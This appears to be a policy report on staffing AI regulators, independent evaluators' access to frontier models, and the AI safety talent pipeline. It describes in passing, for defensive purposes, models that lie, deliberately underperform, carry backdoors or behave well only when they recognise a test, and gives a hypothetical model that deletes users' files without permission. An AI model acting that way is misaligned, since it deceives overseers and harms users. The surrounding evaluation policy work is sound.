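The AI Office's hiring pool is even smaller because staff must be EU citizens and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the Office could hire more people. Many European AI experts move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

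In the United States, the problem is often security clearance. Many AI experts are not US citizens and can't obtain the clearances that crisis work often requires. For citizens, a Secret clearance typically takes several months and the highest clearances can take more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Rules on past drug use may also disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying. Governments could relax some of these rules for work on public models, but someone who inspects a company's model weights or reads intelligence about an attack would still need vetting.

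AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares or options. An official who holds them could profit from a lenient finding about that company or a harsh one about its rival, so conflict-of-interest rules may require the official to sell. Selling can be expensive, and it is especially unattractive to someone who plans to spend only a few months in government. Restrictions on later employment can also last long after the appointment ends.

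Agencies sometimes resolve conflicts of interest by keeping an official away from cases involving a former employer. This works less well in frontier AI, which has so few developers that almost every important case would involve the former employer or a direct competitor.

The UK institute has hired faster than the AI Office. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates, recruit from nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and avoid some bureaucracy. It also started with more money, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one rule helped, but it does suggest that a government can remove several obstacles at once.

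### Independent evaluators need the same people

Hiring outside evaluators doesn't avoid the shortage, because those evaluators recruit from the same small group. METR, for example, has had difficulty competing with AI companies for researchers. Christoph judges that independent evaluators who can assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff.

People also move between these employers. Wout Schellaert tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025. These moves can spread useful knowledge, but they don't add anyone to the field. If the Office hires METR's best cybersecurity tester, it gains an expert but may lose a good contractor.

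The shortage also limits what a budget can buy. If the Office, the UK institute and three nonprofits each receive money for ten more evaluators, they'll be looking for 50 people. If only 20 suitable people are available, much of the extra money will go to higher salaries, longer searches or less experienced staff.

### Borrowing experts

A government can borrow people through secondments, in which employees of one organisation work temporarily for another. Canada, for instance, plans to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other sectors into its public service. Secondments give officials recent knowledge of an industry, and the expert can go back to a well-paid job.

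That return is also the main risk, since an official who expects to go back may avoid offending a future employer. The research von Knebel reviews is mixed. Some studies found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become competent and independent. Others found that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. Long bans on such moves would reduce the risk but also make the government job less attractive.

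Expert panels are quicker and cheaper to set up. The AI Act's scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, can formally warn the Office about a systemic risk. A panel can tell officials which questions to ask, but its membership can skew its advice, and officials may ignore it. The EU's earlier expert group on AI had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

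Contracts suit work that an agency can describe in advance, such as developing a test for one kind of risk. METR's contract with the AI Office is an example. Contracts are less suitable when the agency doesn't yet know what the problem is, or can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

Emergencies need a different arrangement, because an agency can't spend six months recruiting after a model has started attacking computer networks. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the US government couldn't afford to permanently employ hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and that their knowledge would soon become outdated. It proposes a reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. The government would vet them in advance, train them together and call them up in a crisis. It could also pay contractors a retainer to be available at short notice.

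Such a reserve would help most with short, intense work. Mahmood explains that the special status proposed for reservists limits them to 130 days a year. The EU's inquiry into the July hacks has already lasted longer than that, counting from OpenAI's disclosure, and the Commission has not yet formally opened a case. Companies may also refuse to release their best people during a crisis, when the companies need them most. Somebody inside government also has to know whom to call, so the institute wants agencies to list the expertise they already have and train their hiring managers.

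### Private auditors instead of state staff

A more ambitious alternative is to let private organisations do most of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would interview staff and see confidential information such as model internals, training processes and governance records. Audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

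Transparency has limits because companies have good reasons to keep some details of their safeguards secret, and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. But the public shouldn't have to trust a company to check its own work. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors see confidential records and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues add that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

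The hiring obstacles support this argument. A private auditor can offer market salaries, hire within weeks and recruit people of many nationalities. It can also work in several countries, so each government doesn't need to build its own full team.

The proposal grades audits on four levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet, so private auditing can give a government more information but can't yet guarantee that a company hasn't hidden something important.

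The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work from such a system. To guard against poor audits, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods when moving to or from industry, and find ways to depend less on payment from the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

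Those proposals partly concede the main objection, that a state still needs experts to judge its auditors. Someone must assess whether an auditor is competent, notice if its tests are too easy and decide how to respond to an alarming result. Von Knebel warns that a regulator that borrows expertise without building its own can become more dependent over time. Established auditors could also use official accreditation to shut out rivals. The large credit rating agencies lobbied American regulators for an official status that kept out competitors, and the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

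An example with illustrative numbers shows how auditing changes the demand for specialists. Suppose a thorough yearly assessment takes 15 people per developer, there are ten developers, and a careful state repeats the assessment for two of them each year.

| Arrangement | State specialists | Private specialists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state assesses every developer | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Private auditors assess every developer, and the state rechecks two | 30 | 150 | 180 |
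| Private auditors assess every developer, and the state rechecks none | 0 | 150 | 150 |

With private auditors and rechecks, the state needs only a fifth as many specialists as if it did everything itself, which helps a lot if public hiring is the main obstacle. But the field as a whole needs 30 more people. Private auditing would therefore do little about a worldwide shortage of evaluators, unless higher salaries attracted people who would otherwise have built models. Dropping the rechecks would remove the need for those 30 people, but then nobody in government would know whether the audits were good.

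### A law that pays for its own reviewers

Governments can also make the companies they regulate pay for government experts. The US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use the money to review their applications. In return, the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide. Fees now fund a significant part of its drug reviews.

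Von Knebel links this arrangement to faster approvals, but also to more drugs being withdrawn for safety reasons after reaching the market. He lists it among his examples of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The link doesn't prove that the fees caused the withdrawals, and patients benefit when a good drug arrives sooner. The worry about dependence is still reasonable, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates their terms with the industry, which gives companies a regular opportunity to press for faster decisions.

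An AI regulator could copy the funding without the speed targets. The law could set a fixed levy based on a developer's turnover, so a company would pay the same whether the regulator cleared its model or restricted it. The cost would be small for the largest developers. If each of the 38 proposed AI Office posts cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €5.7 million, or an average of €570,000 each for ten developers.

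Even with money from a levy, the Office would have to follow EU pay scales, hire EU citizens and wait months to fill a post. A levy would help most if the same law let the Office pay specialists more and hire them faster.

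## What do evaluators need from the law?

Even skilled evaluators can do little without proper access to the model. With an ordinary customer account, they may learn that the model refuses a dangerous request, but not whether it is capable of carrying out the request. A cap on queries may stop them from running enough trials for a reliable result, and they can't start testing until the model is on sale. Developers can give evaluators much more access than this, but it is mostly up to them how much they give.

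### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

With black-box access to a model, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the reasoning the model writes first. The developer can make this access much better than a customer's by switching off the filters that block harmful requests, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse them. If that version also fails a dangerous task, the public model's failure probably isn't just a refusal.

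Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. For example, testers may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a test has a few fixed answers, they can read off a one-in-a-thousand chance of the dangerous answer instead of asking the question thousands of times. They may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) to bring out abilities that don't show up with ordinary prompts.

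White-box access lets testers examine all of a model's internals, including its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Testers can search these for signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming. They can also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

Information about the model helps testers interpret their results. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: the training data, how the developer sets up the finished product, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. For example, if a model won't answer questions about a pathogen, the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may show that it was instructed to avoid the subject. Companies can disclose this information in more or less detail. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal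 results didn't contradict METR's findings, but full test reports would have let METR compare the two.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a run that went wrong.

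Evaluators need time, documentation and access to the model, and more of one can only partly make up for a lack of another. Access to log-probabilities lets a rushed tester run fewer trials, but a thousand pages about the training data are little use to someone with four days to read them. Documentation also won't reliably expose a backdoor that testers can find only by examining the model's internals.

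Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What testers can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and written reasoning | Basic facts about training and set-up, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Mostly obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Also the company's test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 business days | Hidden abilities and weak points in the safeguards |
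| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Harmful behaviour that questions and answers alone can miss |

By this standard, the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't reach even the lowest level, because they had at most a quarter of the time it requires. Charnock and colleagues think that frontier companies could already provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator that had received white-box access to a closed model, though they could survey only what companies and evaluators had made public by January 2026.

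### Why time and query limits matter

Suppose a model deletes its user's files without permission once in every 1,000 runs of some task. If the runs are independent, a tester has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing this at least once in 500 runs, and a 95 percent chance in 3,000 runs. A tester who stops after 500 clean runs can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below 0.6 percent, which is six times the actual rate. If people run the task a million times a day, they will lose files about 1,000 times a day.

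Realistic tests of AI agents are slow, so the number of runs depends heavily on the time available. If each run takes an hour and the developer allows ten at once, day and night, testers can complete 240 runs a day. But they don't know which task will bring out the behaviour they are looking for, so they may have to divide those runs among ten tasks when only one of them does.

| Time with the model | Total runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour if all runs use the right task | Chance if the runs cover ten tasks |
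|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,680 | 81% | 15% |
| Four weeks (20 business days) | 6,720 | Over 99% | 49% |

In the more realistic case, even four weeks gives the tester only a 50% chance of success. A higher query limit would increase the number of runs just as effectively as a longer testing period, and would use more of the developer's computing power instead of delaying the release. But it wouldn't give the tester more time to read the results and improve the test.

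Running a test more times doesn't help if the model recognises the test and behaves well every time. The tester then needs a way to look inside the model, or evidence from its real use.

### How evaluators get access now

Outside evaluators mostly get access through agreements with developers, who largely set the terms. A Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Careful editing can't easily resolve this, because the same fact, such as a new training method that makes models improve much faster, can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk.

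In October 2026, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what the company removed.

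METR is in the top of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can also dispute. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If an evaluator in this tier publishes no criticism, readers can't tell whether it found nothing to criticize or Anthropic withheld permission.

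Anthropic compared the top tier of access to placing permanent inspectors inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The kind of access is similar, but banking law gives supervisors their powers whether or not a bank agrees, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the tiers itself.

An earlier agreement between the two led to the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up a frontier company's research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.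 It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, also with a lot of uncertainty.

Access to unpublished information changed what METR found. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR found 1.9 on the company's benchmark index, and explained that its figure was higher because it included models that weren't yet public. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report, which no outsider could have done from published documents. The public version understated the acceleration then under way, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

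But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

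One of those conclusions was that METR had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, and its view had changed several times during the study. Other researchers might have settled some of the doubt, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

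Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument against full publication, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic alone decide what to remove, since the company also benefits commercially from the secrecy.

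### What the law can add

The strongest legal tool now in force is the European Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it works. Besides source code, the Commission can ask for a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This access could go further than METR's agreement, which excludes the model's architecture.

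The rules also address ways a company could technically comply while making a test useless. The Commission sets the deadline for access and can specify how fast the connection must be and how many requests it must handle. In the file-deletion example, it could demand enough capacity for 3,000 runs in a week. It can also order the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't learn the test and prepare its model for it.

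According to the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The article doesn't provide for routine testing of every new model. The power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so METR or a university can't use it to demand access for their own studies.

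The most experienced evaluators may also have trouble qualifying as those experts, because the contracts through which they learned to test frontier models can count against them. The implementing rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they share resources. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that gave it access and tokens for running their models. Such ties don't automatically exclude an evaluator, but a developer can formally object to an expert's appointment.

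The Code of Practice covers ordinary testing. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the Code allows other readings. One company could offer black-box queries and another could allow fine-tuning, and both could call their access appropriate.

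The Code already applies to its signatories, and the Act's binding duty to evaluate gives it more force than a promise alone. If the Commission adopted something like the three levels and stated which models need which level, an evaluator could cite a specific entitlement when a company offered five days.

Researchers who test a company's model without an invitation need protection from being penalised for it. They can test a public model only through an ordinary account, and trying to defeat its safeguards may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a rule that protects researchers from these consequences if they act in good faith, for example by reporting a flaw privately before publishing it and by leaving other people's data alone.

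Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and the policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users. A full safe harbour for AI research would cover such studies and restrict retaliation by companies. It would cost little, because nobody would have to build a special interface, but it wouldn't give researchers access to models before release or to their internals.

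US federal law could go much further, but Congress has passed none of the three proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, though most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a company that refused access might be unable to sell its model.

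### Whether evaluators need a mandate

Anthropic's agreements with METR are good evidence that evaluators can sometimes get the access they need without a legal mandate. Under these agreements, METR had 11 weeks with sensitive data, almost three times the Code's 20 business days, although it was studying the company's research rather than testing one model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has also shared confidential material for shorter reviews, including an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers (METR, 2026).

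Voluntary access has sometimes led to critical reviews. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey about how much the company's models helped with research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and framing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown government testers in Britain and the United States how their safeguards work, including known weaknesses, so that the testers could look for others.

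A company that volunteers for evaluation has reasons to make the work succeed. It may want to find its own mistakes, and its staff can explain odd results quickly and informally. A legal duty would give evaluators a firm right to cooperation but could make that cooperation worse, because lawyers might route every question through a formal process and hand over only what the statute lists.

A legal minimum for testing time could plausibly become a maximum, but whether that does harm depends on how the minimum compares with current practice. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, so a binding minimum of 20 business days would have at least quadrupled their time. The same minimum would have cut METR's 11-week study to about four weeks if Anthropic had treated it as a maximum. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by setting a minimum for every developer and leaving evaluators free to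 negotiate for more.

Security is the more difficult objection. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a leak of their notes would help criminals. Log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. A dishonest evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Someone with white-box access might even be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Each additional evaluator also gives spies another target.

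Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work on company premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically and give each person only the material they need, and logs can record who opened what. These protections take staff time, however, and some of the cryptographic tools for examining a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow for large computations.

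A company needs the logs to notice a thief, but EU rules let the Commission order it to switch them off to keep a test confidential. The Commission can do so only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, and its outside experts must maintain their own security protocols. Even so, responsibility for catching a leak would move from a company with a large security team to a public body and its contractors. The EU can reasonably ask for weights in a few serious investigations, but giving every qualified researcher a right to them would be reckless.

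These objections don't address a developer that refuses access. Even willing companies can withdraw access when a contract ends, a release date moves forward or a finding embarrasses them. The UK institute's trouble getting Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 shows that a foreign government may also obstruct access. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations, so the best-known American companies are currently willing. But such an agreement doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, and those that think testing is a waste of time have the least reason to sign.

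Letting developers choose how much testing to allow also distorts what the public learns. If five developers allow deep testing and a sixth refuses, the five will have a record of published problems and the sixth will look clean. A company that cares about its reputation could conclude that refusing is safer. A rule that applies to all six removes that advantage, even if it gives evaluators less access than the most open company would have offered.

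Voluntary reviews are also vulnerable to deception. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game them. This matters less while companies invite evaluators to get honest answers. But if a good review becomes a condition for selling a model or reassuring investors, some companies will be tempted to show evaluators only the favorable data. The Commission can fine a company that misleads it, but an evaluator's main remedy is to stop working with the company and explain why.

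Evaluators don't need a legal mandate to develop new methods, help a willing company fix its safeguards, or study questions legislators haven't considered. Contracts are quicker for this work and can give deeper access. Evaluators also don't need a mandate to examine open-weight models after release, because they can inspect the internals themselves. Good-faith researchers who test closed models from outside would benefit more from a safe harbour than from a right of entry.

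The law needs to mandate access when evaluations have to cover every developer, including unwilling ones. A regulator can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if companies can refuse testing, or fairly compare six companies if only five grant access. It also needs a right of access after a serious incident, when the developer has the most to lose from an honest investigation. In most of these cases, the law should guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time, queries and information. It can reserve white-box access for cases where a weaker test has left serious doubt.

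An evaluator with a legal right of access may still not be allowed to publish what it finds. The EU's rules protect business secrets, and the Commission's experts must keep what they see confidential, so the public might learn less from an evaluation under Article 92 than it did from METR's study. Lawmakers could require a developer to let an evaluator publish its conclusions, and to send the full evidence to a regulator that has its own duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's competitors would still not learn what was speeding up its research, but someone other than Anthropic and METR could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

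## What do people trained in AI safety need from institutions?

Regulators and independent evaluators struggle to find specialists, yet training programmes turn away most applicants, and employers advertise few jobs for beginners. The main reason is that employers want experience that newcomers can mostly get only on the job. Absorptive capacity is the number of new people that existing institutions can employ and supervise well. If it is small, training more people may do little to help regulators or evaluators.

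### From course to fellowship to job

People who want to do research usually take an introductory course, then a technical bootcamp or a part-time mentored project, and then apply for a full-time fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, pairs fellows with researchers at AI companies and nonprofits. For autumn 2026, it offered ten weeks of research with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing power (MATS, 2026). That comes to about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals and travel, so a funder can train several people for the cost of employing one for a year.

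People who run AI safety training programmes expected about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Programmes for other kinds of work had far fewer places. About seven programmes trained people for operations, management, communications and similar work, and together they had roughly 300 places. Policy and governance fellowships probably had several hundred, though some of these may also be counted in the research total.

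Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. An applicant's chance of getting into at least one is higher, because people apply to several. If the same 1,000 people applied to ten fellowships with 30 places each, every fellowship would accept 3 percent, but up to 300 people would get a place.

Competition has still grown quickly. According to the discussion below *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of MATS's leaders, the programme accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who finished the 2025 application. The essay says that applications grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grows by a factor of 1.25. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many applicants but only about twice as many researchers.

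The usual estimate of the field's size is 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated their safety staff from their websites. It put growth at roughly 21 percent a year for technical staff and 30 percent for non-technical staff. At those rates, the field would add about 280 jobs in a year, for more than 2,000 fellows.

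The true number of jobs is probably higher, because the count leaves out many university researchers, Chinese groups and people whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a researcher there would have said 18. Even if the field were three times as large and grew at the same rates, though, it would add only about 830 jobs a year.

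The gap between fellows and new jobs doesn't measure unemployment among fellows, because some return to university or an earlier job, others replace people who leave, and some take another fellowship. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 11 percent did another fellowship afterwards. MATS says that 80 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That is a good result, but those alumni came from one of the most selective programmes and entered the job market before the recent surge in fellows.

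### Why employers want experienced people

In late 2025, MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. It found that technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire. A senior researcher can guide only a few people well, so employers choose people who can work independently from the start.

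A bad hire uses up a supervisor's time, so employers give more weight to a reference from a researcher they trust than to publications or interviews. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months, although three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Such trials would help good candidates get noticed but wouldn't increase the number of supervisors.

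The study is limited because one person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and the report summarises impressions rather than counting answers. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and interviewed fewer policy employers, so the findings are weaker for regulators and think tanks. MATS also had an interest in the results, since it runs a fellowship and was asking for donations. That interest is unlikely to explain the main finding, a shortage of supervisors, because such a shortage isn't an obvious argument for training more juniors.

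Job adverts support this. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 percent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Eleven adverts specified a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that organisations fill through their own networks.

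Other employers sound more welcoming. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a newsletter from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Conor told readers that they often don't need ten or more years of experience. The four-year minimum in the adverts is compatible with this, but it still excludes recent graduates.

MATS's own figures complicate the claim that mentors are scarce. It accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for its winter 2026 programme. Many people are apparently willing to mentor a fellow for a few months. MATS may have rejected the rest because they weren't good enough, or because it lacked the money and space for more fellows. Mentoring a fellow whom someone else pays and houses is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years.

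According to the interviews, some larger organisations clearly had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Permission to fill a post would do more good there than another senior researcher to supervise new staff.

### What AI tools do to junior jobs

AI tools could reduce the need for juniors just as more of them arrive. MATS Research's interviewees said senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than junior ones. Seniors noticed the AI's bad designs and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted its output, which left tangled code that somebody had to rewrite.

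Technical employers still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Over the next two to five years, however, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for this and more people who could choose good research questions and judge what an AI system produced. Most of the technical organisations expected people who invent new approaches to become more valuable within two years. These were forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked how well the predictions in its similar 2024 report held up, according to a reply to a reader's question. The change could also come sooner, because METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty.

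If employers stop hiring junior staff, they will eventually run short of senior staff. An organisation that trains a beginner pays the whole cost, but another may later hire that person, so each employer has a reason to leave the training to others. Funders could correct this by paying for junior posts and for supervisors' time.

AI tools might also make supervision easier. A junior who can get a quick explanation or code review from a model needs less of a senior's time, so each senior might manage more people. It's unclear from the interviews which effect will be larger.

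### An illustrative model of the flow

A shortage of supervisors can leave trained people without places, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise three juniors at a time, and each junior needs supervision for three years. That makes 300 places, of which 100 become free each year. If programmes produce 250 graduates a year, 150 of them find no place.

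| Change | Graduates a year | Juniors who enter a year | Graduates without a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Twice as many graduates | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Ten more seniors | 250 | 110 | 140 |
| Juniors need supervision for two years | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Each senior supervises only two juniors | 250 | 67 | 183 |

Doubling the number of graduates adds no placements, though employers may find better people in the larger group. Ten more seniors can supervise 30 more juniors, which allows 10 more to enter each year. If better training let juniors work independently after two years instead of three, 50 more could enter each year, provided employers had the money to keep them once they no longer needed supervision.

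The number of seniors can also grow. If one in ten of the 100 juniors who finish each year becomes a supervisor and no senior leaves, the field gains 10 supervisors a year. After three years, it could take in 130 juniors annually. If five seniors left each year, or moved to jobs where they supervised nobody, that growth would be half as large.

The model leaves out experienced people from other fields, who may need little supervision. Thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described the move into AI safety as the hardest career change they had made. Several employers had trouble judging experience from outside the field, and some asked whether candidates had attended community events or knew the field's vocabulary. An organisation that learned to recognise good managers from government or industry could add senior staff without waiting for juniors to become senior.

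### How laws and testing bodies create posts

Some skills are hard to learn outside the institutions that use them. MATS Research's interviewees said that technically strong candidates often didn't know which agencies existed or how officials make policy, and that much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. Similarly, an engineer applying safety research to a commercial model may have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and can't practise that without access to the company's systems.

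A testing body creates jobs by hiring evaluators. A law can create them in several places, since the regulator needs enforcement staff, companies need people to carry out their new duties, and either may need outside auditors. The EU AI Office, for example, has grown rapidly, though many of its staff don't work on AI safety.

Europe's data protection law is a precedent for regulation that creates specialist jobs inside companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. They include public bodies and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a membership body, estimated in 2016 that Europe would need at least 28,000 officers. In 2019 it estimated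 that about 500,000 organisations had registered one.

Organisations evidently responded fast, but they didn't create 500,000 full-time jobs. The law allows organisations to share an officer, hire an outside contractor or add the role to an existing employee's work. If each officer served ten organisations, 50,000 people would be enough.

The quality of the work varied too. A law can require a company to appoint a data protection officer much more easily than it can make the company listen to that person. In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe collected more than 17,000 replies from officers and their employers. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and clearly defined tasks, but the authorities also found some with too little time or money and some with conflicts of interest. In 2020, Belgium's authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance,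 risk and audit departments, and so had to check their own decisions.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, created work mainly for auditors. Managers of listed companies had to assess their controls against errors and fraud in financial reports, and larger companies also had to have an outside auditor check those controls. The larger companies had to comply from November 2004, just over two years after the Act passed.

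The auditing profession could expand this quickly because it already had licences, university courses and firms in which managers routinely supervise juniors. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 also left thousands of experienced people looking for work. The effect on jobs is hard to measure because companies bought much of the new work by paying existing firms for extra hours.

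Some of that work was excessive. Early audits examined many minor controls, and in 2007 the auditors' regulator told them to concentrate on the risk of serious errors. The average annual cost for companies in a government survey then fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. But the audits did serve a purpose, since roughly one in six companies reported a serious weakness in its controls in the first year. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the outside audit, so jobs that depend on a legal requirement can disappear when that requirement is removed.

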